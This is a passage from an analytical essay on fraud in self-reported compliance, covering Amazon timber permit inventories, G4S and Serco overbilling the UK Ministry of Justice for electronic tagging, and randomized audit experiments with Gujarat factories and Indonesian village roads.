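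The permits generally listed more timber of the valuable species than the survey implied. Brancalion told the Brazilian environmental news site ((o))eco that the excess grew with the price of the wood (*Estudo científico aponta fraudes em Planos de Manejo Florestal*). The most valuable species was ipê, a very durable hardwood. Greenpeace's *Imaginary Trees, Real Destruction* (2018) cites a University of São Paulo analysis, unpublished at the time, in which 77 per cent of 586 inventories in the state of Pará listed more ipê than the likely natural maximum.

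Mark Schulze, a co-author of the *Science Advances* study, argues in Oregon State University's *Logging permit fraud threatens timber species* that consistent overestimates of the most expensive species are unlikely to be random mistakes. Random mistakes should produce underestimates as well, and the same reasoning applies to the quarries in Jharkhand.

There could still be another honest explanation. Loggers look for land with a lot of valuable timber, so the areas where they apply for permits should have more ipê than the regional average. They also have more reason to search for ipê than for cheap species. A survey from the 1970s can't show how much ipê stood on one property forty years later.

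Two other findings make fraud a more likely explanation. A small group of forest engineers had signed most of the plans with inflated volumes, and there is no obvious reason why those engineers would have worked in richer forest. When the researchers visited some of the sites with the most implausible inventories, they found that almost 40 per cent of the trees listed as ipê were other, cheaper species, and that over 30 per cent of the samples had overstated diameters. These shares come from sites the researchers already suspected, so they can't be applied to every plan in Pará.

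Exaggerating a tree's diameter is an efficient way to create false volume. The volume of a trunk of a given height rises with the square of its diameter, so overstating the diameter by 20 per cent overstates the volume by 44 per cent. An inspector who only counted stumps would find nothing wrong, because the tree existed and left a stump. Inspectors also have to measure the stump and identify the wood. The Brazilian team identified wood using magnifying lenses, laboratory samples and the colour of the sawdust, which is greenish or yellowish for ipê.

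Satellites allow a cheaper version of the same test. *Mapping the limits to timber traceability at origin* (Franca, Persson and colleagues, 2025) compared timber paperwork from Pará, Brazil, for 2009 to 2019 with satellite maps of logging. The study matched 16.8 million cubic metres of timber to the exact areas where loggers had permission to cut. About a quarter of that volume was recorded as coming from areas with no visible sign of logging.

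Very careful logging can be hard to see from above, but loggers reported taking about as much timber per hectare from these areas as from those with visible damage. Clouds could have hidden some of the logging. Franca and colleagues suggest that some holders probably never intended to harvest the full amount and wanted the permits to cover timber from elsewhere. Such timber was plentiful, since at most 45 per cent of the logging detected by satellite could be matched to permits. One expert estimates in Mongabay's *Amazon fraud 101* (2024) that applicants file 20 per cent of management plans in the Brazilian Amazon only to get the credits.

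### What stump counts miss

Inspectors often reach the forest after the timber has left it. OSINFOR (2018) describes a three-day inspection in September 2016 of a plot that the holder had logged in the 2014–2015 season. If the stumps were missing, the agency could still punish the holder, but the timber could already have been sawn, exported and used in a building. Finer and colleagues criticised the system as a whole because officials checked papers in transit or at the port and inspected the forest after the harvest.

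Stump counts also can't show where the illegal timber came from. An inspector who finds bare ground where the plan lists a cedar knows that the tree's papers were used for other timber, but not which park or Indigenous territory that timber came from. The counts also miss illegal loggers who work without papers, because they don't appear on any plan.

Even if every stump is genuine, illegal timber can enter the supply chain at the sawmill. In *Radar contra la tala ilegal se expande*, an interview in the Peruvian business newspaper Gestión, OSINFOR head Williams Arellano explained that the rules used to assume a mill could turn 80 per cent of a log into sawn timber, but most species yield between 50 and 56 per cent. A mill with papers for 100 cubic metres of logs could therefore sell 80 cubic metres of boards, of which 24 to 30 might come from illegal logs. Peru's forest service, Serfor, has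 since cut the assumed yield to 56 per cent, which leaves much less room for illegal timber.

Mills' records are often too poor to show the difference. Arellano said in Gestión's *La mitad del bosque en Perú* that only 16 per cent of timber businesses keep electronic logbooks. The rest have paper logbooks, out-of-date logbooks or none at all.

### The Yacu Kallpa shipments

Inspections became more aggressive in the mid-2010s. *Impacto de la supervisión de las concesiones forestales maderables en el cumplimiento* (Solís, 2017) reports that a joint operation by Interpol, OSINFOR and Peru's tax and customs authority found 213,982 cubic metres of illegally moved timber in 2014.

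The best-known case concerns the *Yacu Kallpa*, then the only ship carrying timber directly from Peru's Amazon to the United States. US agents boarded it in Houston in September 2015 and impounded timber. About a month later, Peruvian prosecutors tried and failed to unload several hundred tons of timber from the ship in Iquitos, and it left for Mexico. It reached Tampico in February 2016. OjoPúblico's *The odyssey of the Yacu Kallpa* reports that OSINFOR had warned that the timber was of illegal origin. According to Global Witness' *Undercover footage exposes exporters' complicity*, more than 96 per cent of the cargo on this second voyage was illegal.

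The inspectors' success provoked violence. CBS News reports that someone firebombed a forest inspectors' office in Pucallpa, Peru's main sawmill city, a week after the failed seizure. Eight police officers were hurt while trying to dismantle burning barricades. Protesters burned a coffin bearing the name of Rolando Navarro, the head of OSINFOR. President Ollanta Humala dismissed Navarro on 14 January 2016, and the official announcement gave no reason, according to The World's *Peru just fired its top anti-illegal logging official* (2016). Navarro later fled the country in fear for his life.

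His dismissal also affected the inspections. CBS News reports that aggressive, targeted inspections ended, the agency sidelined its drones, and looser requirements made it harder for customs officers to establish where exported timber had come from. Global Witness' *Buyers in good faith* (2017) adds that, under pressure from the timber sector, the government rolled back new powers it had given prosecutors.

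The dispute continued after Humala left office. In 2019 Global Witness complained in *New analysis shows illegal logging of the Peruvian Amazon is continuing* that the government had weakened OSINFOR's independence, in violation of Peru's trade agreement with the United States. Global Witness campaigns against illegal logging, so it is not neutral, but its central point is plausible. An agency head whom the president can dismiss without explanation has a reason to avoid inspections that anger powerful people.

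### Who is responsible for a false paper

Peru's foreign trade minister defended the Houston cargo to the US trade representative, writing that it met Peru's "formal legal requirements" and that neither the government nor the exporters had known until after the ship sailed that over 95 per cent of the timber was illegal. Even if this is true, it does not justify the system, because loggers who invent trees in their plans can meet every formal requirement, and inspectors may discover the fraud only when they go to the forest.

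Exporters also said they had bought the timber in good faith. One company, Inversiones La Oroza, owned 80 per cent of the wood on the *Yacu Kallpa*. According to OjoPúblico's *Peruvian authorities grant thousands of hectares*, the company had bought the confiscated wood from third parties rather than taking it from its own concessions. It seems harsh to punish a buyer for a stranger's false plan when the state approved that plan and accepted the papers.

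However, if official-looking papers were a complete defence, exporters would have no reason to ask where cheap timber came from. They could buy from whoever offered the best price and leave the risk with small suppliers who may be hard to trace or fine. Global Witness also filmed exporters undercover and argues that the footage shows they were complicit, so at least some may have known more than they admitted.

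Buyers can also check some of the risk themselves, because OSINFOR publishes its inspection results in an online database. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, used earlier inspections to grade the risk of timber in 855 reports. According to Mongabay (2018), it graded 44 per cent as high risk, 20 per cent as medium and 36 per cent as low. But the Center for International Environmental Law, quoted in Global Witness' *Buyers in good faith*, suspects that exporters use the database to decide which timber to send to countries with laxer controls.

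US law makes importers partly responsible for checking that their timber is legal. I-AML, a site about money laundering, reports that the American company Global Plywood admitted failing to exercise due care when it bought about 1,200 cubic metres of illegal hardwood from three Peruvian suppliers. In Peru, prosecutors opened 52 cases involving about 125 people and companies. None had reached trial when CLIP's *Madereros peruanos sancionados cambian de corteza* reported on them during the pandemic, which had also stopped OSINFOR's field visits. The regional government of Loreto granted La Oroza more concessions between 2016 and 2019, while the company was under criminal investigation.

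### Inspections in 2025 and 2026

OSINFOR made 840 inspections in 2025, covering just over a million hectares. Gestión's *Entre la legalidad y la tala ilegal* reports that the agency verified the harvest of 110,659 authorised trees and confirmed the legal origin of 504,292 cubic metres of timber. The agency also found 63,051 cubic metres of unauthorised logging, about 11 per cent of the two volumes combined. Satellite images and software for detecting selective logging identified 28 cases, involving 10,534 cubic metres.

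Arellano said that 47.7 per cent of the timber harvested in Peru in 2023, the latest year with a completed estimate, was of illegal origin. He added that 35 per cent of the illegal logging took place outside permitted areas, where inspectors have no list of trees to check. The 11 per cent figure for 2025 is not an estimate of the illegal share nationwide. It also can't be compared with the 68 per cent in Finer's study, which is a share of concessions rather than timber.

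Concession holders can now gain financially from passing an inspection. In 2025 OSINFOR issued 173 certificates of compliance, which reduce the fee for harvesting timber. It also carried out 81 five-year audits of concessions, and 54 per cent were favourable, which allows the holder to apply to extend its contract by at least five years. A holder that expects to profit from the forest for many years has more to lose if an inspector finds no trace of a cedar where there should be one.

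OSINFOR still works under the law that created it, Legislative Decree 1085. OSINFOR (2026) describes how the agency will select outside contractors to carry out inspections and five-year audits from five regional offices, including Iquitos and Pucallpa. This could help the agency reach more concessions before the timber is gone. The inspectors will also be contractors, but they will be chosen by the agency, not by the concession holders whose trees they count.

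## British tagging contractors that overcharged the Ministry of Justice

In England and Wales, courts and prison governors can order someone to wear an electronic tag and stay at home for set hours, typically 7pm to 7am. From 2005 until early 2014, G4S and Serco ran this service for the Home Office and then for the Ministry of Justice, which took over the contracts in 2007. In 2013 the ministry accused both companies of charging it more than it owed. They had billed for some people who were in prison and a few who were dead.

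The Ministry of Justice had the companies' bills but no independent way to check whether a person listed on them was at home wearing a tag. Inspectors in Peru, by contrast, could walk to the coordinates of a listed tree and look for a stump.

### What triggered a charge

The tag sent a signal to a box in the person's home, and the box alerted the company if the tag was out of range during the curfew. The companies charged a daily monitoring fee. The National Audit Office's *The Ministry of Justice's electronic monitoring contracts* (2013), a memorandum from Parliament's spending watchdog, puts the total cost at £722 million over the first eight years. In two G4S cases it describes, the fee works out at about £5 a day.

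Extra charges were very profitable. In the court judgment *Serious Fraud Office v Serco Geografix Limited*, Davis (2019) explains that the core computer system cost about the same however many devices Serco supplied, so its margin on each device was likely to rise as it supplied more. Serco would have spent even less when it charged for someone who had no tag.

The companies and the ministry disagreed about when the fee should start and stop, and about what counted as one charge.

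| Situation | Companies' reading | Ministry's reading |
|---|---|---|
| One person has several court orders | One fee for each order | One fee for the person |
| The company visits but can't fit a tag | The fee starts the day after the first visit | No monitoring, so no fee |
| Monitoring has stopped | The fee runs until a court or prison formally closes the order | The fee stops too |

The companies held the data that could show whether anyone was being monitored. Courts and prisons knew when they had made or ended an order, but the ministry did not bring that information together. The Home Office had planned to give its staff remote access to the companies' databases, but dropped the project in 2006 because of problems with transferring the data securely. With that access, officials would still have relied on the companies' own records, but they could have compared them with the bills.

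The ministry did not know how many people it was paying to tag. It had the companies' count of "cases", about 90,000 in 2012–13, and some of its answers to parliamentary questions confused orders with people. The overbilling also distorted its plans. A forecast for the next tagging programme used 2011 data that turned out to be overstated, according to the National Audit Office's *Electronic monitoring infographic* (2017).

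### A bill with no end date

A bail order usually has no fixed end, because nobody knows when the case will finish. Both companies' systems needed an end date to work properly, so G4S entered the year 2020 and Serco the year 3000. The companies said an earlier date might close an order before the court wanted it closed.

Suppose a court bails a man with a curfew, and the tagging company charges £5 a day. He wears the tag for 60 days, which costs £300. Another court then sends him to prison, and the company collects its equipment. The company keeps the order open because the bail court never sends a formal notice. Two years later, the company has charged £3,950 for 790 days, including £3,650 for days when he had no tag. If he was on bail under two orders and the company charged for each, the bill is £7,900.

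An official who checked this bill against the list of open orders would find nothing wrong, because the order is open and the rate and number of days are correct. To see the problem, the official would have to compare the bill with the date the equipment was removed, or with the prison's list of inmates.

Some real bills closely followed this pattern. G4S collected its equipment from one man in September 2011, after the police confirmed that he was starting a two-year prison sentence. By 20 May 2013 it had charged about £3,000 for another 612 days. G4S says it asked the court four times in 2012 to confirm his bail status, but the paperwork still hadn't arrived.

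In another case, Serco tried to install equipment in July 2008, but the property's owner said the person to be tagged was not welcome there. When Serco went back in October 2010, it learned that nobody had lived at the address for 18 months. It billed about £15,500, covering almost five years, for someone it had never tagged there.

### How the overcharging surfaced

The contracts were due to expire in April 2013, and the ministry asked companies bidding for the next contracts to supply information. G4S's figures for the average length of an order looked wrong to the procurement team, and the company could not explain them satisfactorily.

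Checking the average length of orders is a good way to look for ones that nobody has closed. If 99 orders last 90 days each and one stays open for 1,000 days, that order raises the average by about a tenth.

The ministry's spending totals might also have prompted questions. Between 2010–11 and 2012–13 the number of cases fell 22 per cent but spending rose 6 per cent, so the average cost of a case rose from £876 to £1,200. Longer curfews could also have raised the average, so the totals alone would not have proved overcharging.

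In May 2013 the accountancy firm PwC began a forensic audit of the G4S contracts, and the ministry later extended the audit to Serco. PwC's staff visited the companies' call centres, watched employees fit tags, tested the billing systems and reviewed individual cases. They also worked out how many orders the companies were billing for when no equipment was installed.

The companies had recorded many of the failed visits and removals themselves, so that comparison did not require secret documents like the ones that exposed the Soviet whaling fleets. PwC estimated the potential overcharge at tens of millions of pounds. By November 2013 the audit had cost the ministry more than £2 million.

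In July 2013 the justice secretary, Chris Grayling, told Parliament that the charges also included some for people who had left the country. According to Hansard (2013), the official record of debates, he said the overcharging went back at least to 2005 and possibly to the previous contracts, which began in 1999.

He also admitted that the ministry's contract managers had found some of the billing problems during a routine inspection in 2008. They seem to have had little idea of the scale, and the ministry took no substantive action. G4S says it explained its billing to the ministry in writing in 2009.

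The National Audit Office also notes that a joint report by three inspectorates in 2008 identified weaknesses in how courts, police and other bodies administered curfews, and that a follow-up in 2012 found many of them remained. The ministry had a team to check the companies' performance, but the service levels listed in the memorandum concern installation, monitoring, removal and reporting, so a company could meet all of them and still bill for someone in prison.

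### Why the excess was hard to prove

Neither company denied charging in these ways. In the example of the man on bail, the excess is £3,650 under the ministry's reading of the contract and nothing under the company's. Prison records can prove that he was in a cell, but not what the contract said about paying for him. PwC could only estimate how much the companies had charged beyond what the ministry's interpretation allowed.

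The companies had a reasonable argument for keeping orders open. Only a court or prison could end an order, and a company that closed one by mistake might leave a defendant unmonitored. A second order could also mean extra work, such as a visit to explain its requirements. The ministry had agreed to changes that gave it a rebate when more people had several orders at once, which suggests it knew the companies charged for each order.

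A company can keep an order open without charging for it. G4S's management later accepted that it had not been appropriate to bill for periods when no monitoring was taking place. The companies also had little financial reason to ask the courts for written confirmation that monitoring should end. In one case, a court told G4S in November 2010 that a man no longer needed to be monitored, but G4S did not ask for written confirmation until December 2012. In another, Serco asked for confirmation after the audit had begun and closed the order the day after receiving it. By then it had charged for about two and a half years with no equipment in place.

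Even if the ministry was right about the contract, a prosecutor would still have had to prove dishonesty. Serco insisted that it had followed its genuine interpretation of the contract and had been open about it. The ministry's failure to act on what it learned in 2008 can't have made dishonesty easier to prove.

Serco agreed to let PwC look for dishonesty in its internal emails. G4S refused, and Grayling referred the company to the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes complex fraud. The SFO opened a criminal investigation into both companies' contracts in November 2013.

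The Serious Fraud Office did not prosecute anyone for the disputed bills. Davis writes that the investigation found no evidence that Serco had dishonestly charged for people who did not exist. For G4S, the office's *Statement of Facts*, which the company agreed, says there was too little evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction.

### The fraud that the companies admitted

While reviewing documents for the billing investigation, Serco's parent company found emails about a different scheme and reported them to the SFO. Both companies had misled the ministry about how profitable the contracts were.

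The contracts entitled the ministry to half the value of any "unanticipated cost efficiencies". Every six months, each company had to send the ministry a spreadsheet of its actual revenues and costs. By overstating its costs, a company could hide profits that the ministry might have asked to share or used to negotiate a lower price.

Serco had forecast a profit margin of about 14 per cent, but by late 2008 it was making 24 per cent. At first it hid some of the difference by moving costs from other parts of the group onto the tagging contracts. When it ran out of such costs in 2011, a subsidiary called Serco Geografix began charging its parent £500,000 a month for invented costs. Serco paid these charges and got the money back as a dividend. Three reports to the ministry included about £12 million of these false costs.

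G4S reported costs up to March 2012 £70.7 million higher than those in its internal accounts. It accepted that it had dishonestly included about £42.8 million of the difference. It kept the margin in its reports below 10 per cent, while an internal presentation from 2011 showed a margin of 39 per cent. In January 2012 a manager suggested that the company should "resist any efforts to analyse the financial model in great detail".

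These frauds were easier to prove than the overbilling because the contract wording was clearer. G4S's contract defined costs as those "actually incurred", and investigators could compare the company's reports with its internal accounts. They also had emails and presentations in which staff discussed hiding the difference.

### Settlements and failed prosecutions

The SFO dealt with both companies through deferred prosecution agreements. Under such an agreement, a company accepts terms such as a penalty, a judge approves them, and the prosecution goes no further if the company complies. In 2019, Serco Geografix took responsibility for three offences of fraud and two of false accounting. In 2020, G4S Care and Justice Services took responsibility for three offences of fraud.

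Serco paid the ministry compensation as part of a £70 million civil settlement in 2013, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO announces DPA in principle with Serco Geografix Ltd* (2019). Its subsidiary later paid a £19.2 million penalty. *Approval Of UK's Fifth DPA Concludes SFO Investigation Into Serco Companies* (2019), a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, puts the compensation at £12.8 million and lists a further £3.7 million for the SFO's costs.

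G4S first offered the ministry credit notes for £23.3 million. It settled for £121.3 million in 2014, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO receives approval in principle for DPA with G4S* (2020), and agreed to a £38.5 million penalty in 2020. It also paid £5.9 million in costs, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *G4S DPA* (2020). The civil settlements included compensation for the hidden profits, so they do not show how much either company overcharged for tagging.

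The deterrence condition from the first section gives a rough measure of these penalties. If Serco gained £12.8 million from its false reports, gave it all back and lost another £22.9 million in penalty and costs, false reporting would have lost money on average only if the chance of detection was above about 36 per cent. The real threshold was probably lower, because Serco also had to withdraw from bidding for the next tagging contracts. But with so little checking before 2013, the companies had little reason to expect detection.

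Serco Geografix's outside auditor, Deloitte, didn't stop the fraud either. Trendall (2019), in *Serco to pay £23m after Serious Fraud Office probe*, reports that the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, fined Deloitte £4.2 million over its audits of the company for 2011 and 2012.

Serco and G4S both admitted fraud, but the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) failed to convict any individuals. In April 2021 it offered no evidence against two men in the Serco case, and the judge directed the jury to find them not guilty, according to the SFO. It had charged three former G4S executives in September 2020, and that prosecution also failed.

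### Records the companies did not control

The ministry was responsible for the prisons and courts whose records it needed to check the companies' bills. Each month, it could have compared the names and dates of birth on the bills with the list of people in custody. An official could then have questioned any charge for a day when the person was in prison.

Court records would have revealed other cases. A bail order has no purpose once the defendant has been sentenced, and the court's file should show the sentence even if nobody has told the tagging company. Warrants would have helped to identify people who had absconded. In one disputed case, a court issued an arrest warrant in February 2011, three months after Serco had removed the equipment, but Serco continued to bill the Ministry. The civil register of deaths would have identified the few people who had died.

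A match would have been a reason to investigate, not proof of a wrong charge, because two people can share a name and date of birth, and clerks make mistakes. The registers would also have missed some people whom the companies had never tagged. A court's file can show that it ordered a tag, but not that anyone fitted it. To check that, the ministry could have telephoned or visited a random sample of people.

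If one billed order in 20 was for someone with no tag, 60 of these checks would have had about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such order. The ministry could also have started with the orders billed for the longest time. Courts could impose a curfew as part of a community sentence for no more than six months, so the ministry had reason to query any such curfew billed for longer.

### Tagging contracts since 2014

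Capita took over the fieldwork, and by 2017 G4S was supplying tags again, according to the National Audit Office's *The new generation electronic monitoring programme* (2017). The government still lacked access to suppliers' data, which the National Audit Office's *Electronic monitoring* (2026) lists among the weaknesses of the contracts that ended in 2024.

Under the current contracts, which the ministry awarded in 2023, Serco again fits tags and monitors the people who wear them. Allied Universal Electronic Monitoring, formerly part of G4S, supplies the equipment. By December 2025 the prison and probation service had a database that received live data from both companies. Officials can see much more than in 2013, but they still depend on what the contractors record. In February 2026 the service was unsure whether the systems were capturing and processing the data correctly.

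The service is also introducing its own system for courts, probation staff and the Home Office to enter tagging orders. It could then check the contractors' records against a list of orders that the contractors did not write. In May 2026 about 21 per cent of the orders in the new system contained errors, and the service did not expect to finish introducing it until December.

Serco can still meet one of its performance targets without fitting a tag, as long as it visits 95 per cent of adults up to twice within the time allowed. In February 2026 it met the target but had tagged only 62 per cent of the people it visited after those two attempts. The prison and probation service says that it has charged Serco the maximum penalties the contract allows for poor performance. Outsiders can't judge how strong a deterrent these are, because the government refused to publish the amounts. In *Serco*,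 a written answer to Parliament, the minister Dakin (2025) said that publishing them would be likely to harm the company's commercial interests.

Courts, prisons and other bodies still leave orders open by mistake. In March 2026 about 8,900 people had an active order but no tag, 24 per cent of everyone who was supposed to have one. Some of those orders should already have been closed, while others were for people who should have been wearing a tag, and the service was still checking which were which. Whether the ministry now pays for orders left open by mistake depends on what triggers a payment under the current contracts.

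## Field experiments on auditors in Gujarat and Indonesia

Companies usually hire and pay the auditors who check them, and an auditor who reports too many problems can lose the client. This may explain why Deloitte failed to stop the fraud at Serco Geografix, but one bad audit can have many causes. Economists working with governments in India and Indonesia tested how much such arrangements affect an audit's truthfulness. They randomly assigned some factories and villages to a different kind of audit, then compared them with the rest. They changed who chose, paid and checked the auditor in Gujarat, and how likely a government audit was in Indonesia.

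### Factories that hired their own auditors

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) regulates about 20,000 factories in western India. Here the GPCB is the overseer and the factories are the contractors. The factories must keep the pollution in their wastewater and chimney gas within legal limits, and a factory that exceeds those limits saves the cost of cleaning up.

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered the more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Under this system, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited in three seasons of the year, measured the pollution and reported to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB).

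The court had foreseen some of the danger. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could not audit the same factory more than three years running, and GPCB could disqualify anyone who filed false reports. But a factory that had to change auditors still chose the next one, so a reputation for leniency helped auditors win work. Factories reported paying 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. GPCB considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. Industry asked the court to scrap the audits because GPCB didn't follow them up, but the court refused.

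For 2009 and 2010, GPCB and the researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to the reform. The other 240 kept the old system.

| | Old system | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool |
| Average fee | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Back-checks of a random 20 per cent of readings |
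| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year |

Staff from engineering colleges did the back-checks, measuring the same pollutants at the same points, typically about ten days after the auditor. The colleges never audited factories of this class, so they had no clients to protect. Auditors knew that one reading in five would be checked, but not which ones.

In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The accuracy score averaged the differences across pollutants, so an auditor who overstated one and understated another could still have scored well.

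### Readings just below the limit

The limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney gas, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 73 per cent of factories between 112.5 and 150, and 7 per cent above the limit. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges back-checked a sample of these factories without warning the auditors. The colleges found 19 per cent in the same band and 59 per cent above the limit.

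Readings can bunch below a limit without anyone lying. Factories might spend just enough to comply, or the government might have set the limit at a level most factories could narrowly meet. In either case the back-checks should have bunched in the same place, and they didn't. The back-checks also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. Auditors have no reason to hide clean factories, but they will miss them if they skip the measurement and write down a safe number.

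Another innocent explanation is that factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run their cleaning equipment properly that day. This may account for part of the gap, but probably not most of it, because factories under the reform also knew their audit dates and the gap there was much smaller.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The reform cut that by 23 percentage points, to about 5 per cent. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still put 39 per cent of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

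The most useful comparison is between audits by the same firm. Some firms, including 15 in the second year, worked at the same time for factories that hired them and for factories under the reform, where somebody else did the hiring. A firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the reform. Because firms that had been writing false reports became more truthful under the reform, it didn't succeed just by attracting more honest auditors.

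### Why only the dirtiest factories cleaned up

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reform. Most of the improvement was in wastewater, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group contributed a lot to that average. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They think the high readings were genuine, because those factories had records of earlier violations.

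The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The factories that cleaned up were mainly those far above the limits, probably because a truthful report was more likely to bring them a severe penalty. When GPCB's own inspectors found pollution at up to one and a half times the limit, GPCB threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 per cent.

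The reform also didn't clearly change the share of factories that submitted no audit, which was about 30 per cent in a given year. Some of these factories had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them, while others risked a penalty. The researchers found signs that, under the old system, the factories that didn't file included especially dirty ones. Back-checks test the accuracy of the audits that are filed, but to get the missing ones, GPCB would have had to pursue the factories themselves.

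### Which part of the reform mattered

The experiment doesn't show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every factory in the reform group received all the parts. The sample was too small to test them separately, and some would probably have failed on their own. If a factory still chose its auditor, an auditor whose truthful report passed a back-check might not be hired again. If the central pool paid more but nobody checked the work, the auditor could keep the extra money and skip the measurements as before.

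The pay for accuracy started a year after the rest of the reform, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution under the reform had been falling through 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when the new pay began. The comparison group had no similar jump. But the researchers had also just shown auditors how the formula scored their first-year readings. Learning how closely their figures had been compared with the back-checks might have made auditors more careful even without the money.

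There is weaker evidence that back-checks mattered by themselves. Near the end of the trial, auditors working under the old system reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a back-check.

Higher profits are a less likely explanation. The fee rose by 21,000 rupees, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 more than not doing it. For many auditors, honest work under the reform may have been less profitable than dishonest work under the old system. They may still have valued honest work if they expected GPCB to disqualify auditors exposed by the back-checks.

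The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory, including the factories' spending on cleaner equipment, and brought benefits of $7,300. These figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

### More inspections with little effect

GPCB also sends its own inspectors, and during the same period the research group tested whether more visits would help. The group doubled the inspection rate for some factories and required GPCB to assign the extra visits at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly.

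They suggest that the random visits were poorly targeted. When GPCB chose which factories to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. It reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so a randomly chosen factory usually had little to fear from a visit. Under the deterrence condition from the first section, doubling the probability of detection has almost no effect if the penalty is close to zero.

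Duflo and colleagues (2018) used a statistical model of GPCB's decisions to estimate that inspections GPCB targeted at factories where it expected the worst violations reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. They also found that GPCB had poor information about which factories were polluting, so better measurements would have made its targeting more effective. GPCB still needed random back-checks to learn whether its auditors told the truth.

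### Core samples from Indonesian roads

While factories in Gujarat hid what they had done, the problem in Indonesia was that villages billed for materials and labour that never went into their roads. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages in East and Central Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme, funded by a World Bank loan, gave a typical village about $8,800. An elected village team bought the materials, hired the workers and reported the spending.

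The team could agree with a supplier to inflate a receipt and split the excess, or bill the programme for work that villagers had done for free. Because the reported spending had to match the grant exactly, the theft would not show up in the totals.

Olken therefore produced an independent estimate of what each road had cost. After construction, engineers dug ten square holes, each 40 centimetres wide, at random points in the road and measured the layers. They used these measurements and the road's size to work out the amount of each material. Surveyors asked suppliers and recent buyers outside the village about prices, and interviewed workers about wages and unpaid work.

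Some sand blows off the truck even when nobody steals any. To allow for this, the team built four 60-metre test roads with known quantities of material and measured them by the same method. The allowance is still approximate, so the comparison between groups of villages is more reliable than the estimate of the total amount missing.

Olken measures missing spending as the natural logarithm of the reported cost minus that of the estimated cost. If a village reports $1,000 for a road that cost an estimated $758 to build, the measure is ln(1,000/758), or 27.7 per cent, which was the average in villages outside the audit group.

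Before construction began, Olken's staff told 283 villages that the government's audit agency would definitely audit them, and the agency confirmed this by letter about two months later. The other villages kept the usual audit chance of about 4 per cent. Average missing spending fell to 19.2 per cent in the villages told to expect an audit, equivalent to putting about $825 of every reported $1,000 into the road. Estimates of the reduction range from 4.8 to 9.1 percentage points, depending on the statistical method, and Olken settles on about eight.

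The whole reduction came from quantities of material and labour. Villages had hardly inflated prices, which an auditor could easily check with another supplier. Quantities are harder to check, because few people can tell how much rock lies under a finished road. The threat of an audit seems to have been enough, because villages that had an early audit during construction did no better than those still waiting for one.

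### What the auditors could prove

Village teams that were certain to be audited would not necessarily be punished. The auditors reported problems in 90 per cent of villages, but most of these problems were procedural. Half of the villages kept their daily expenses ledger incorrectly, and 38 per cent had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers. A missing receipt, for example, is suspicious, but it doesn't show that anyone stole the money.

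The audits still contained useful information. Villages with better marks for administration had less missing spending in the engineers' independent survey, so the auditors hadn't simply sold good reports. The auditors also read their findings aloud at a public meeting, which could embarrass officials even when a prosecutor had too little evidence to bring a case. The audits had their largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. Missing spending in those villages fell to about 6 per cent.

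Some officials may have found another way to profit. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. The auditors did not look at family ties. Hiring relatives could have been a way to find reliable workers, but Olken found no similar increase for other well-connected villagers, which makes favouritism more likely.

An audit cost the government $335 per village and reduced theft by about $468. Olken suggests that auditing a quarter or half of the villages might bring most of the benefit for much less money, although he didn't test this.

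### Villagers as monitors

Some villages also tried monitoring by residents. The project team had to explain its spending at three public meetings. But people in Java rarely attend without a written invitation, and the village head usually decided who got one. Olken's staff arranged for 300 or 500 extra invitations in each of these villages. In some, they attached an anonymous comment form, which people could return in a sealed box.

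Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 points but made no difference to missing materials, which were a much larger part of the budget.

Workers cheated of their wages would gain personally from complaining. More gravel in the road benefits the whole village, so each person can leave it to someone else to complain. Villagers' perceptions of corruption matched missing wages no better than missing materials, so a lack of information doesn't seem to be the reason.

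The comment forms reduced missing spending by about 5 to 9 percentage points when schoolchildren took them home, but not at all when neighbourhood heads distributed them. The comments were also more favourable when the heads distributed the forms. The heads had probably given them to people who liked the project. The village officials were in effect choosing their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat had done.

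### Tradable quotas in Surat

An auditor who visits three times a year measures very little of what a factory emits. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) evaluates an alternative that GPCB began testing in 2019 on large coal-burning factories around Surat. GPCB required 318 factories to install monitors that measured particulate matter continuously, and assigned 162 of the factories by lottery to a new pollution market. The other 156 stayed under the old limits.

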